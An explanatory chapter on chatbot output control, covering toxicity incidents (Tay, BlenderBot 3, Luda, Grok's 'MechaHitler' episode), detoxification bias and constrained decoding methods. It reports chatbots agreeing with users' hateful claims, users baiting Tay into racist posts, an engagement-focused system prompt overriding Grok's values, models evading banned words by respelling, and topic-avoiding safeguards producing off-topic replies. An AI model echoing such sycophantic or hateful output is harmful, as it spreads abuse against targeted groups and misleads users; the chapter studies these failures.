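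Luda 2.0, which generated its own sentences, officially launched in October 2022. Scatter Lab rated 99.56% of a random sample of its replies safe, according to Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*. At that rate, someone who received 300 replies would see one or two unsafe ones.

### Continuing and agreeing with what the user says

In the table above, a toxic opening raised every model's chance of toxic output. In a chat, the opening includes whatever the user has typed.

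A reply that is harmless on its own, such as "I agree with you!", can be offensive when it follows a hateful statement. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) therefore distinguish systems that generate offensive content from "yea-sayers" that agree with offensive content from a user. They cite a test in which Microsoft's chatbot Zo replied "Heck women:(" to the claim that women exaggerate their problems at work.

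People often agree with offensive comments in conversation. For *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) collected 2,000 Reddit threads, had two models, DialoGPT and GPT-3, add a reply to each, and asked five crowd workers to judge every thread. Reddit users agreed with 42% of offensive comments but only 13% of safe ones. The models were also almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. Baheti and colleagues suggest that Reddit users who dislike an offensive comment mostly don't answer it. If so, their disapproval leaves no text for a network to learn from, and removing insults from the training data would not correct the imbalance.

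A chatbot built to discuss any subject has to respond to every kind of opinion. Meta released one such chatbot, BlenderBot 3, to adults in the United States in early August 2022. Within days, *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that it repeated stereotypes about Jews and expressed uncertainty about whether Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. Meta said that conversational systems sometimes mimic and generate offensive remarks, which could apply both to remarks learned from training text and to agreement with users. BlenderBot 3 could also pick up material from web searches.

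Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reported that users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 messages as inappropriate, or roughly 290. An earlier count had given 0.16%. These figures probably miss many replies that agreed with a user's offensive opinion, because that same user decided whether to flag them. Only a quarter of participants gave any feedback.

Meta did not withdraw the chatbot, which already had safety classifiers and changed the subject when a topic seemed sensitive. The company planned to use the feedback to improve it. The deployment eventually produced more than 353,000 conversations.

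### Learning from users after release

Normally a user's message affects only its own conversation. If the developer also uses messages to shape future replies, one group of users can change what everyone else reads.

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter in March 2016. Within 24 hours, users had baited it into racist and antisemitic posts, including praise of Hitler, and Microsoft took it down, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated effort by some users. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes how Tay first parroted users and later generated offensive posts of its own. Parroting requires no learning, so only the later posts suggest that users had changed the system itself.

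Taking Tay offline stopped its posts but did not make it safe for a chatbot to learn from users. For BlenderBot 3, Meta collected feedback first and retrained the model later, which left time to screen the data. Its algorithms discarded suspicious feedback or gave it less weight, and one of them judged each user's behaviour across several conversations. A customer service model trained on its own chat logs carries the same risk, though it would pick up offensive text from users more slowly.

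### Instructions that shift the whole persona

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), attributed this to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. The update restored outdated instructions and was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

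xAI says it removed and varied parts of the instructions to find out which lines were responsible. It identified three:

- Grok should "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- It should understand a post's "tone, context and language" and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and an editor could easily have approved them as notes on style. According to xAI, together they led Grok to put engaging the user above its "core values" and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread. The operator's instructions thus strengthened the tendency to agree with users.

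The company's explanation is plausible but incomplete. It published its conclusions but not its experimental results, and Engadget notes that some of the offensive replies came without any prompting, which imitation of users explains less well. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025) quotes a post in which Musk said he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem with the system prompt. He blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the underlying model. Both the instructions and the underlying model could have contributed, since an instruction can make a reply more likely only if the model is able to produce it.

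After the July failure, xAI removed the outdated code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. It had also published the prompt after Grok repeatedly raised false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in May 2025, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Publishing the prompt did not prevent the July failure, which came from code upstream of the bot.

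### What post-training changed

The models in Gehman's table had learned only to predict text. Current chatbots also go through post-training, which makes polite replies and refusals more likely, so GPT-3's 50% figure doesn't indicate how often they produce offensive text.

The early evidence suggested that this kind of training helps. Dinan and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that further training on a small, carefully chosen set of texts could effectively limit toxic output. In Meta's 2022 safety and bias tests, BlenderBot 3 without its added safeguards did better than OPT-175B, the general language model that Meta built it from.

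Complaints give a rough indication of which problems are common in more recent chatbots. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort about 53,000 Reddit posts and comments into seven categories of risk. The posts and comments were about seven major chatbots and dated from November 2022 to June 2025. People mentioned unreliability most often. This fits the idea that falsehoods have become a more common problem than offence, but the counts reflect what Reddit users discuss, and people may discuss errors more simply because they use chatbots for work.

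Later changes to a product can weaken the effect of post-training. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo et al., 2025) cites studies in which further training on harmless data or small changes to the system prompt made models less safe. Adding retrieval could also make them less safe. An airline that connects its chatbot to the fare conditions to stop false promises should therefore test again for offensive replies, even if the model passed before.

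The product's purpose also matters. Scatter Lab, the company behind Luda, later launched Zeta, a service for chatting with fictional characters. A reporter who tried it for Asia Economy's *High User Immersion on Scatter Lab's AI Platform 'Zeta'* found profanity and vulgar language "rampant". One reporter's trial can't establish a rate, but the company's earlier figure of 99.56% evidently did not hold for all its products.

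### Why a list of words cannot define offence

A banned-word list is the obvious remedy, and in Gehman's test it lowered GPT-2's figure for harmless openings only from 48% to 43%. Baheti's data help to explain why. The crowd workers judged 179 of DialoGPT's 2,000 replies offensive. A list of 378 bad words, phrases and patterns matched 3.35% of these, which is six replies. The other 173 offended without any listed word. DialoGPT's developers had removed threads containing offensive phrases from its training data, so the model had learned to insult people in clean language. GPT-3 swore more, but the list still missed 235 of its 389 offensive replies. (Baheti and colleagues deliberately included many offensive threads, so these totals overstate how often the models would offend in ordinary use.)

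A reply made up of harmless words can be offensive because of the message it answers. "People with your condition should stay at home" is ordinary advice to a passenger who asks about flying with a contagious infection, but an insult to one who asks for wheelchair assistance. A rule applied only to the reply cannot tell these cases apart.

Scatter Lab tested its first Luda chatbot for six months with about 2,000 people and banned biased and violent words that came up in their conversations. When 820,000 people later used the chatbot, they found many other ways to draw out discriminatory remarks, as the company's chief executive admitted in *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (Kim and Chea, 2021). The chief executive gave the example "I don't like that person", which is discriminatory only in some circumstances. For the new version, the company had three people judge whether each piece of data was discriminatory.

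Quotation causes the opposite problem. If a passenger reports that a crew member used a slur, an accurate summary of the complaint may have to include the word. Whether text is appropriate also depends on the audience. Dinan and colleagues mention a chatbot that read out a news article containing the sentence "Santa Claus is definitely dead", which would bother few adults but is unsuitable for a six-year-old.

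People disagree about what is offensive even when they can see the context. Baheti's crowd workers reached an agreement score of 0.42 on whether a comment was offensive, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers counted a comment as offensive if at least two of the five workers did, so some comments labeled offensive seemed fine to the majority.

Organisations also need different standards. Goh and colleagues note that a maker of aircraft parts may worry little about hateful content and a great deal about wrong technical details, while the maker of a companion chatbot may have the opposite priorities. They also describe a refund chatbot that answers a message about self-harm. Its reply may be kind and safe, but the company may not want the chatbot to handle the subject at all. A general safety classifier is not designed to flag such a reply.

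### What detoxification removes by mistake

Developers detoxify a model by filtering its training data, training it further or changing how it selects tokens. Many of these methods use a classifier to identify toxic text, but classifiers depend too much on individual words. Gehman and colleagues cite several studies in which classifiers overestimated the toxicity of texts that mention a minority, such as "I'm a gay man", and of texts in African American English.

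In customer service, this means some people get worse service even though their messages are harmless. Suppose the airline's software blocks any conversation its classifier labels toxic. A passenger who asks whether a same-sex couple can share a family booking might then get a scripted refusal, while one who asks about a heterosexual couple gets an answer.

If developers remove whatever Perspective rates as toxic from the training data, they are likely to remove a disproportionate amount of writing by African American authors. Gehman and colleagues warned that the resulting model could work less well on text by users who are not white, but their experiments did not test this.

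The usual toxicity measurements can hide the damage that detoxification does to a model. If a detoxified model stops producing sentences like "I'm a gay man", a classifier that wrongly labels such sentences toxic will record an improvement, although the model has only become less able to talk about gay people. Developers can detect this by testing the model on harmless text in different dialects and about different groups, and having people who know the dialect or belong to the group judge the results.

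Avoiding sensitive subjects altogether can also make replies seem off-topic, as Meta acknowledged about BlenderBot 3, which changed the subject to avoid them. Users flagged 1% of its messages as off-topic, about nine times as many as they flagged as inappropriate, though Meta did not say how many of the off-topic messages came from the safeguards.

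## Forcing and banning words during generation

Some requirements are about specific words, even though a word list cannot define offence. The airline's lawyers want every answer about refunds to include "within 14 days" and no answer to include "guaranteed". Developers can enforce such rules exactly, because the network only outputs probabilities and ordinary software picks each token. In constrained decoding, this software excludes tokens that would break a stated rule.

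Gârbacea and Mei (2022), in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, call a constraint hard if every output must satisfy it, and soft if it only steers the output towards what the user wants. Soft constraints can go unmet, especially when there are several. A line in the system prompt asking the model to avoid "guaranteed" is a soft constraint. Constrained decoding can make it a hard one by blocking the word, but the model can still make the same promise in other words.

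### Banning single tokens

To ban tokens, the software needs only a list of them. At each step it sets their probabilities to zero and divides the other probabilities by Z, the total probability of the tokens that remain:

P′(w) = P(w) / Z

Engineers call this masking. In the toy refund reply, the network gave "fully" a probability of 0.5 after "Yes", "partly" 0.4 and "always" 0.1. If the airline bans "fully", the remaining probabilities are divided by their sum, Z = 0.5, so "partly" rises to 0.8 and "always" to 0.2. "Fully" can no longer appear there, and the extra computing time is negligible. But "Yes, always refundable", an even bolder promise, has become twice as likely, because masking raises the probabilities of all remaining tokens by the same factor, whether they lead to true or false sentences.

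Tokens also don't always match whole words. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model might split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning the first token would also ban every other word that starts with it. A single word can also have several token forms, and a ban has to cover them all. For example, "guaranteed" may appear with a capital letter, with a space in front, or as "guarantee" plus "d".

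Longer lists of banned phrases do more damage. Paech and colleagues banned phrases that the model Gemma 3 12B overuses in fiction, such as "voice barely above a whisper". When they banned 8,000 patterns by token, GPT-5's rating of the stories' quality fell from 68 to 28 out of 100. The text became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent.

### Banning whole phrases

Suppose the lawyers also ban "money-back guarantee". "Money" and "back" are harmless words, so the software should not ban them everywhere. It can compare the latest tokens with the beginning of the phrase and mask the phrase's final token only when all the earlier ones match. This takes one quick comparison per step and guarantees that this sequence of tokens never appears. However, by the time the mask applies, the reply already reads "We offer a money-back", and the model may well finish it with "promise".

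A backtracking sampler avoids this by returning to the place where the phrase began. The Antislop sampler works as follows:

1. After each new token, the software searches the text for banned words, phrases and patterns.
2. If it finds one, it goes back to the first token of the match and lowers that token's probability.
3. It draws again from the tokens that are still reasonably likely and continues from there.

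In the example, the software would return to "We offer a" and might continue with "refund if you cancel in time". It searches the generated text rather than individual tokens, so it can find a banned word however the model splits it. It can also find patterns with variable parts, such as "it's not X, it's Y".

The probability of the first token falls according to a ban strength s between 0 and 1:

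p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

At full strength, the penalty divides a listed phrase's probability by ten billion, which in practice is a complete ban. Lower settings let a phrase through when there is no good alternative. Suppose a user asks for an essay about tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" is on the list with a strength of 0.2. Its probability drops from 0.99 to 0.0099. The next candidate, "mural", has a probability of 0.0005, about 5% of that. If the sampler ignores tokens with less than 10% of the top token's probability, "tapestry" still appears. Lower settings are sensible for style, but a legal ban needs full strength.

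At full strength, the sampler suppressed all the banned patterns in Paech's tests, and the judged quality of the stories rose slightly. But the system generated 69% less text per second with 1,000 banned patterns, and 96% less with 8,000. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, partly because their software generated text in chunks before checking it. An airline with twenty banned phrases would backtrack far less often, but it would have to delay the text on the customer's screen slightly, because the customer would notice if the software removed words they had already read. The quality results come from fiction, and the paper leaves the suppression of toxic text to future work.

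### Requiring a phrase

Requiring the phrase "within 14 days" is harder than banning it, because the phrase could begin at almost any point and no single token violates the requirement. If the software only prevents the reply from ending until the phrase appears, the phrase may be tacked on at the end as an afterthought.

The usual solution builds on beam search, which keeps several partial drafts instead of one. At each step it extends every draft by one token and keeps only the most probable results, a group called a beam. Drafts that contain an awkward required phrase would soon drop out of an ordinary beam. Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, therefore keep a separate beam for each number of required tokens that a draft already contains. The input is the model's usual prompt plus a list of required words and phrases.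 After five steps, counting each word as one token, the airline's grid might contain these drafts:

| Required tokens placed | One draft in this beam |
|---|---|
| 0 | You can get a refund |
| 1 | You can get refunds within |
| 2 | Refunds are available within 14 |
| 3 | Claim refunds within 14 days |

At each step the software can add a token to which the model assigns a high probability, which keeps the draft in the same row, or start a required phrase, which moves the draft down one row. If the draft is partway through a required phrase, the software must add that phrase's next token. "Refunds are available within 14" must therefore become "Refunds are available within 14 days", which is then ranked against the other drafts in the bottom row.

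The search returns only finished drafts from the bottom row, so any reply it returns contains the phrase. It can fail to return a reply if no such draft ends within the length limit. The running time is proportional to the number of required tokens, the beam size and the length of the text, although a computer can process the rows in parallel.

An older method keeps a separate beam for every combination of required phrases that a draft might already contain. With k phrases there are 2^k combinations, so each additional phrase doubles the number of beams. *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) instead keeps one beam of fixed size, however many phrases there are. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) therefore lists the 2018 method's computational complexity as constant in the number of constraints.

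Grid beam search tends to leave rare required words until last, according to *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (Papay and Klinger, 2026). It compares drafts that have used the same number of required words, even if the words differ. A draft that has already used a rare word looks less probable than one that has used a common word, so it tends to drop out. The paper's "fair" version subtracts from each draft's score an estimate of how hard its remaining words will be to fit in. Papay and Klinger tested the methods by having a small model, TinyLlama-1.1B, write 1,000 one-sentence stories, each of which had to contain five random words.

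| Method | Beams for five required words | Average time per story |
|---|---|---|
| One beam per combination | 32 | 46.6 seconds |
| Grid beam search | 6 | 21.2 seconds |
| Fair grid beam search | 6 | 22.0 seconds |
| Dynamic beam allocation | 1 | not tested |

Ordinary grid search tended to put common words earlier, with a small but clear correlation of −0.10 between a word's frequency and its position. The fair version showed no significant bias and found slightly more probable sentences. With a larger model and related words, like those in a real sentence, ordinary grid search had a stronger bias (−0.28), and the fair version removed most of it.

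These methods worked well in translation. Hokamp and Liu automatically extracted a glossary of software terms and forced the translations to use it. BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100, rose by about 2 points for German and French and by almost 14 for Portuguese. The methods are a less natural fit for chatbots. Papay and Klinger kept the required words out of the prompt to isolate the effect of the search, but an operator would normally put "within 14 days" in the prompt as well, and the search would then rarely have to force it.

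### Restricting the whole reply

A developer can also define the complete set of permitted replies. Simple patterns need only a finite automaton, a procedure that reads tokens one by one and moves between a fixed number of states. An automaton for "within 14 days" needs four states, for zero, one, two or three words of the phrase found so far. A context-free grammar can also describe structures nested to any depth, because its rules can refer to themselves. Developers use such grammars mainly for program code and JSON, a format of nested fields that other software can read.

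A small grammar for the refund question might be:

```
reply   ->  "Yes, within " number " days."
         |  "No, this fare is non-refundable."
number  ->  digit  |  digit number
digit   ->  "0" | "1" | "2" | ... | "9"
```

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes how to apply a grammar at each token. A program called an incremental parser takes the grammar and the text so far, and returns every token that could come next. The software masks all the others. If the reply so far is "Yes, within 1", the parser allows only another digit or " days." The method works with greedy decoding, sampling and beam search.

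This method requires access to the model's token probabilities, which OpenAI's service did not offer in 2023. OpenAI and other providers have since added options for enforcing a JSON schema, which is a list of the fields a reply must contain and the type of value in each. Companies that run open models themselves can use tools such as Outlines and XGrammar, which are built into common serving software.

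If the tool works correctly, every completed reply follows the grammar, though a reply that reaches the length limit may break off in the middle. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) found that other tools often crashed or produced incorrect output. Tools must also compute in advance how the model's tokens line up with the grammar's symbols. The same paper reports that existing methods took tens of minutes to do this for common grammars, and that its own method was almost 18 times faster.

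*JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tests such tools by counting the schemas that a tool accepts without an error and those for which the model's output complies. The compliance rate is the second count divided by the first. If a tool accepted 80 of 100 schemas and produced valid output for 72, its compliance rate would be 72/80, or 90%. A company should look at both counts as well as the rate, because a tool can reach a high rate by rejecting every difficult schema.

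The refund grammar has a more basic weakness, which is that it permits "Yes, within 9999 days." The airline could fix this by building a new grammar from the booking record for each reply, so that it permits only the correct number.

### How masking can choose the wrong reply

Masking can distort the choice between permitted replies even if each one is acceptable. Suppose the airline permits only "Yes, within 24 hours" and "No, this fare is non-refundable". The model starts with "Yes" with a probability of 0.9 and with "No" with a probability of 0.1. The permitted continuation has a probability of only 0.01 after "Yes", but 0.9 after "No".

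Both "Yes" and "No" can begin a permitted reply, so the software masks neither when it picks the first word, and it picks "Yes" 90% of the time. Only one continuation is permitted after "Yes", so masking raises its probability from 0.01 to 1. The software therefore produces this sentence 90% of the time, even though the model gave it a very low probability.

Proper conditioning instead divides the unconstrained model's probability for each complete reply by the sum of those probabilities, 0.009 + 0.09 = 0.099.

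| Reply | Unconstrained model | Token masking | Proper conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, within 24 hours | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 90% | 0.009/0.099 = 9% |
| No, this fare is non-refundable | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 10% | 0.09/0.099 = 91% |

The same model and the same list of replies thus lead to opposite answers, depending on the decoding method. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, express the difference in a formula. To sample correctly, the software would have to choose each token w according to

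Q(w | text so far) ∝ P(w | text so far) × c(text so far + w)

where c is the probability that the unconstrained model, continuing from there, would end up with a permitted text. In the example c is 0.01 after "Yes" and 0.9 after "No". Masking in effect rounds every c above zero up to 1.

Park and colleagues also demonstrated the effect on a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that permits only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. The model started with 0 about half the time, and from there the only permitted string was 00000, which ends in the wrong digit. The share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that the distortion persists in speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, when it uses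 the same token-by-token masks.

The 9% figure only reflects the model's probabilities, which may be wrong for this fare, so it is not necessarily closer to the truth than the 90% figure. The sum, 0.099, may be more useful to the airline, because it means that about 90% of the model's probability falls on answers that are not on the list. The right answer may be "Yes, but only for medical reasons", which nobody has approved. In that case the best response is to send the question to a human.

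### Correcting the distortion

Correction is easy when only two replies are permitted, because the software can calculate the probability of each complete reply and compare them, as in the table. The same method works for any short list. But a grammar can permit billions of replies, and for most of them nobody can calculate c exactly.

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes rejection sampling, in which the software generates complete texts until one satisfies the constraint. Each permitted text then has exactly the right probability of being produced. The average number of attempts is 1 divided by the total probability of the permitted texts, so the airline would need 1/0.099, or about ten. If that total were one in a million, it would need a million attempts. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2025) propose accepting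 some distortion of the probabilities in exchange for less resampling.

Park and colleagues' remedy, called ASAp, learns from its earlier samples. It starts like masking, with every c set to 1. If its first sample is "Yes, within 24 hours", the software records that the permitted continuation had a probability of only 0.01 and lowers c after "Yes" to 0.01. The next time, "Yes" has a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "No" still has 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the chance of "Yes" is 0.009/0.109, or 8%. Once the software has also sampled "No", it has both values of c and reaches the correct 9%.

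ASAp provably converges to the correct probabilities for any grammar, but it may need many samples, which is a drawback when a customer asks a question only once. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of repeated sampling took up to 20 times as long as masking. With the number of samples they allowed, ASAp's output was on average even further from the correct distribution than plain masking's.

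Sequential Monte Carlo spreads the work over several drafts of one reply. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, introduced it for steering language models, at a cost similar to beam search. In the version by Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, the software repeats three steps:

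1. *Extend.* It adds a token to each draft, using masking.
2. *Reweight.* It multiplies each draft's weight by the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens. Slower checks, such as running a piece of code, can change the weight too.
3. *Resample.* It draws a new set of drafts in proportion to the weights, so that promising drafts multiply and poor ones disappear.

Of ten drafts of the airline's reply, nine would typically start with "Yes" and one with "No". At the next step, each "Yes" draft gets a weight of 0.01 and the "No" draft gets 0.9. The "Yes" drafts then have 0.09 of the total weight of 0.99, which is again 9%. But the method depends on luck when there are few drafts. The chance that all ten start with "Yes" is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, in which case reweighting cannot produce a "No".

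Loula and colleagues tested the method on several tasks, using ten drafts. They used versions of the small model Llama 3.1 8B to write database queries and to translate descriptions of a goal into a formal planning language.

| Share of correct answers | Database queries | Planning goals |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 53% | 6% |
| Grammar masking | 56% | 9% |
| Masking with corrected weights | 60% | 8% |
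| Full method with extra checks and resampling | 62% | 42% |

Masking improved the answers despite its distortion, and correcting the weights helped only with the queries. The improvement in the planning task came mostly from an extra check that simulated whether a plan would reach the proposed goal. The researchers call the gains from correcting the distortion modest. They suspect that the bias is less severe in formal languages than in ordinary prose. If so, the bias would matter more for a chatbot than these scores suggest. The extra checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but the system also has to generate ten drafts instead of one.

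Another approach is to estimate c with a simpler model. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, present Ctrl-G, which trains a hidden Markov model to imitate the large one. A hidden Markov model is a much cruder statistical model of text, but software can calculate exactly how likely it is to satisfy any constraint written as a finite automaton. Ctrl-G then multiplies the two models' numbers:

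P(next token) ∝ P_large(next token) × P_guide(constraint satisfied later)

If the guide's estimated chance of a permitted ending were 0.02 after "Yes" and 0.8 after "No", the airline's system would answer "Yes" in 0.018/0.098, or 18%, of cases. That is much closer to the correct 9% than 90% is. The constraint always holds, because the guide gives zero probability to any token that makes the constraint impossible to meet. Developers train the guide once for each large model and can then change the constraints without retraining it. The amount of computation grows with the length of the text, the size of the automaton and the square of the number of hidden states in the guide.

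When text had to end with "in the park", a tool that only masked tokens produced nonsense ending in "an heavily secured.in the park", while Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park". In a 2024 test of story editing under such constraints, human judges were satisfied with Ctrl-G's output over 30% more often than with GPT-4's, although the model Ctrl-G controlled had only 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 received the constraints only through its prompt, and current models follow instructions much better.

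Özgü and colleagues' SHIM is a lighter way to guide generation under a grammar. It generates 1,000 unconstrained texts, checks which of them the grammar permits, and trains a small classifier to predict this from the parser's current state and the next token. Its output was four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking's, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions, and took at most 1.25 times as long to generate. Developers can also train the large model itself to fit the grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, which raised scores by 9.8 points on average over greedy decoding with masks and added no computation at generation time.

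### Valid form and correct content

A reply can follow its schema and still contain wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a JSON schema, and checked every value in the replies. GPT-5.4, which came first overall, followed the schema in 99.3% of cases. But it got 79.8% of individual values right, and only 46.9% of its replies had every value right. The best model on ordinary text got 83.0% of values right, while the best on long meeting transcripts got 23.7%.

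In one example, the source described someone as a "country music artist" and the reply said "American country music artist". No schema check would detect this difference. But the marking was strict. "United States" counted as wrong where the answer key had "American", so the share of false statements was lower than these scores imply. The researchers also switched off reasoning where they could. They work for a company whose own model ranked sixth.

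Researchers disagree about whether constraints make the content worse. Several studies since 2024 have found that models reason less accurately when they have to answer in JSON. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that small models are affected most, because they need to write out intermediate steps and a rigid schema forces these steps into fields designed for other software. It describes the result as output that fits the schema but gives the wrong answer.

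Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, attribute most of the loss to unequal comparisons. The earlier tests often changed the prompt and the requested format along with the decoding method. Nguyen and colleagues kept everything else the same in a puzzle where the model has to join the last letters of several names. Six models reasoned in ordinary prose, and a second model then extracted the answer, with or without constraints. The constraints improved accuracy for all six, by 3 to 6 percentage points. However, four of the six did clearly worse when they reasoned inside a JSON field than when they reasoned freely and only the final answer had to fit a format. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, scored 77% with its reasoning in JSON and 90% with free reasoning. The two sides therefore agree more than it seems, and the practical advice is to constrain only the final answer.

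Nguyen and colleagues also prove that masking cannot lower the probability of the correct answer if the prompt and reasoning stay the same and the constraint permits that answer. This is because masking divides the answer's probability by Z at every step, and Z is never more than 1.

The airline example satisfies this theorem, but masking could still do harm there. If "No" is correct, masking raises its probability from 9% to 10%, but it also raises the probability of the false "Yes, within 24 hours" from 0.9% to 90%. This is not a loss under the theorem, because a reply outside the permitted set is as much a failure as a false one. For a public service, masking may therefore make errors harder to catch, because software can recognise a reply that is not on the list and pass the question to a person, but it cannot recognise a false reply in approved wording.

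### Why a guaranteed string is not a guaranteed meaning

All these methods control strings of characters, so they cannot reliably prevent the promises that worry the airline's lawyers. A ban on "guaranteed" does not stop the model from writing "You will definitely get your money back". Paech and colleagues cite earlier work on translation in which models got around bans with small changes in spelling or related forms of the same word. Adding "guarantee", "definitely" and "certainly" to the list makes the ban harder to get around, but no list can cover every way to make a promise. The ban also blocks "Refunds are not guaranteed", a warning the lawyers would want customers to read.

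Requiring a phrase also doesn't guarantee that the text is correct. If passengers must apply for a refund within 14 days, a generator forced to include "within 14 days" could still write "The money will reach your account within 14 days", which is about payment rather than the application deadline, or "You do not need to apply within 14 days", which contradicts the rule. Similarly, a grammar can require a number after the euro sign, but it will accept €128 even when the correct amount is €182.

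The airline can control the meaning of each sentence by permitting only complete sentences that staff have approved. The result is close to a template system in which a neural network chooses the sentence. The network can still choose the wrong one, as the two-reply example shows.

ChatGPT provided a public example of a string ban around the beginning of December 2024, when users noticed that it stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same effect, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had earlier made false and damaging claims about both men. Hood had threatened to sue after ChatGPT said he was guilty in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and ChatGPT could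 write that name again within days.

OpenAI did not explain how the block worked, but replies that stopped mid-sentence suggest a separate filter on the output rather than a change to the model. Such a filter reliably keeps a name off the screen, though it leaves the false claim in the model's parameters. A question that avoids the name, such as one about "the mayor who was involved in the bribery scandal", could still bring up the claim. The filter also affects everyone else who shares the name. If the airline used one, a passenger called Brian Hood could ask about a booking and get an error message.

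## Steering wording through training and instructions

A filter that blocks a name blocks it for everyone with that name. Developers can also use methods that make some wordings more or less likely without ruling any out. With these, a model could avoid the false claims about one Brian Hood and still answer a passenger of the same name. Most companies now use the simplest of these methods, a written instruction in the system prompt, but the older methods show more clearly what steering can and cannot do.

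### Control labels and weighted scores

In conditional training, the network learns from examples that carry a label. Suppose an airline wants to switch between brief and detailed replies. Software labels every reply in the training data as brief or detailed, and the network learns to predict the reply from the conversation and the label. In symbols, it learns P(y | x, z) instead of P(y | x), where x is the conversation, y the reply and z the label. Once the system is in use, the airline picks the label.

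Weighted decoding leaves the network as it is and changes the score of each candidate word w:

score(w) = score so far + log P(w | conversation, text so far) + Σᵢ λᵢ × fᵢ(w)

The first term is the score of the words already written. Each feature fᵢ measures some property of the word, such as how rare it is, and the developer chooses its weight λᵢ. A positive weight makes words with the property more likely, and a negative weight makes them less likely. Because the formula uses logarithms, adding λᵢfᵢ to the score multiplies the word's probability by e^(λᵢfᵢ), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

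Take the word after "Yes" in the toy refund reply. If the airline defines a feature that equals 1 for "always" and 0 for every other word, sampling gives these results:

| Weight on the feature | fully | partly | always |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| −2 | 55% | 44% | 1.5% |
| −5 | 56% | 44% | 0.07% |
| −∞ | 56% | 44% | 0% |

An infinite weight is equivalent to masking the token, which bans it, but any finite weight leaves some chance that the model will generate "always".

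### What people thought of a steered chatbot

See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, compared the two methods on a small sequence-to-sequence chatbot. They trained it on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which two people receive short invented biographies and get to know each other. The researchers tried to control four attributes:

| Attribute | Weighted decoding | Conditional training |
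|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Worked | Failed |
| Specificity (use of rarer words) | Worked at moderate weights | Worked over a narrower range |
| Relatedness to the user's last message | Worked by the researchers' measure | Failed |
| Asking questions | Worked partly, with side effects | Worked |

Conditional training failed on repetition because the training data contained too few repetitive replies for the network to learn what the label meant. It failed on relatedness because that attribute depends on how the reply relates to the message, and the network picked up only a very weak connection. The network did learn to ask questions at almost any rate the researchers chose, from 1.4% to 97.7% of replies.

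Weighted decoding had trouble controlling questions because it scores single words, while whether something is a question depends on the whole sentence. A penalty on words such as "how" also discouraged statements such as "I'm learning how to knit", and a bonus could produce "What???????". High weights also caused nonsense. When a user mentioned studying law, a moderate bonus for rare words led the chatbot to ask how long the user had been studying, but a larger one produced "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test".

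Crowdworkers then chatted with 28 versions of the system for six turns each and rated the conversations, with over 100 people per version. Less repetition improved every rating, and asking more questions or using rarer words made the chatbot even more enjoyable to talk to. The best version asked a question in 66% of its replies, compared with 29% for people in the original conversations. It scored 3.1 out of 4 for enjoyment, level with the chatbot that won a 2018 competition after training on about twelve times as much text. However, crowdworkers still rated the best version far below real people for seeming human.

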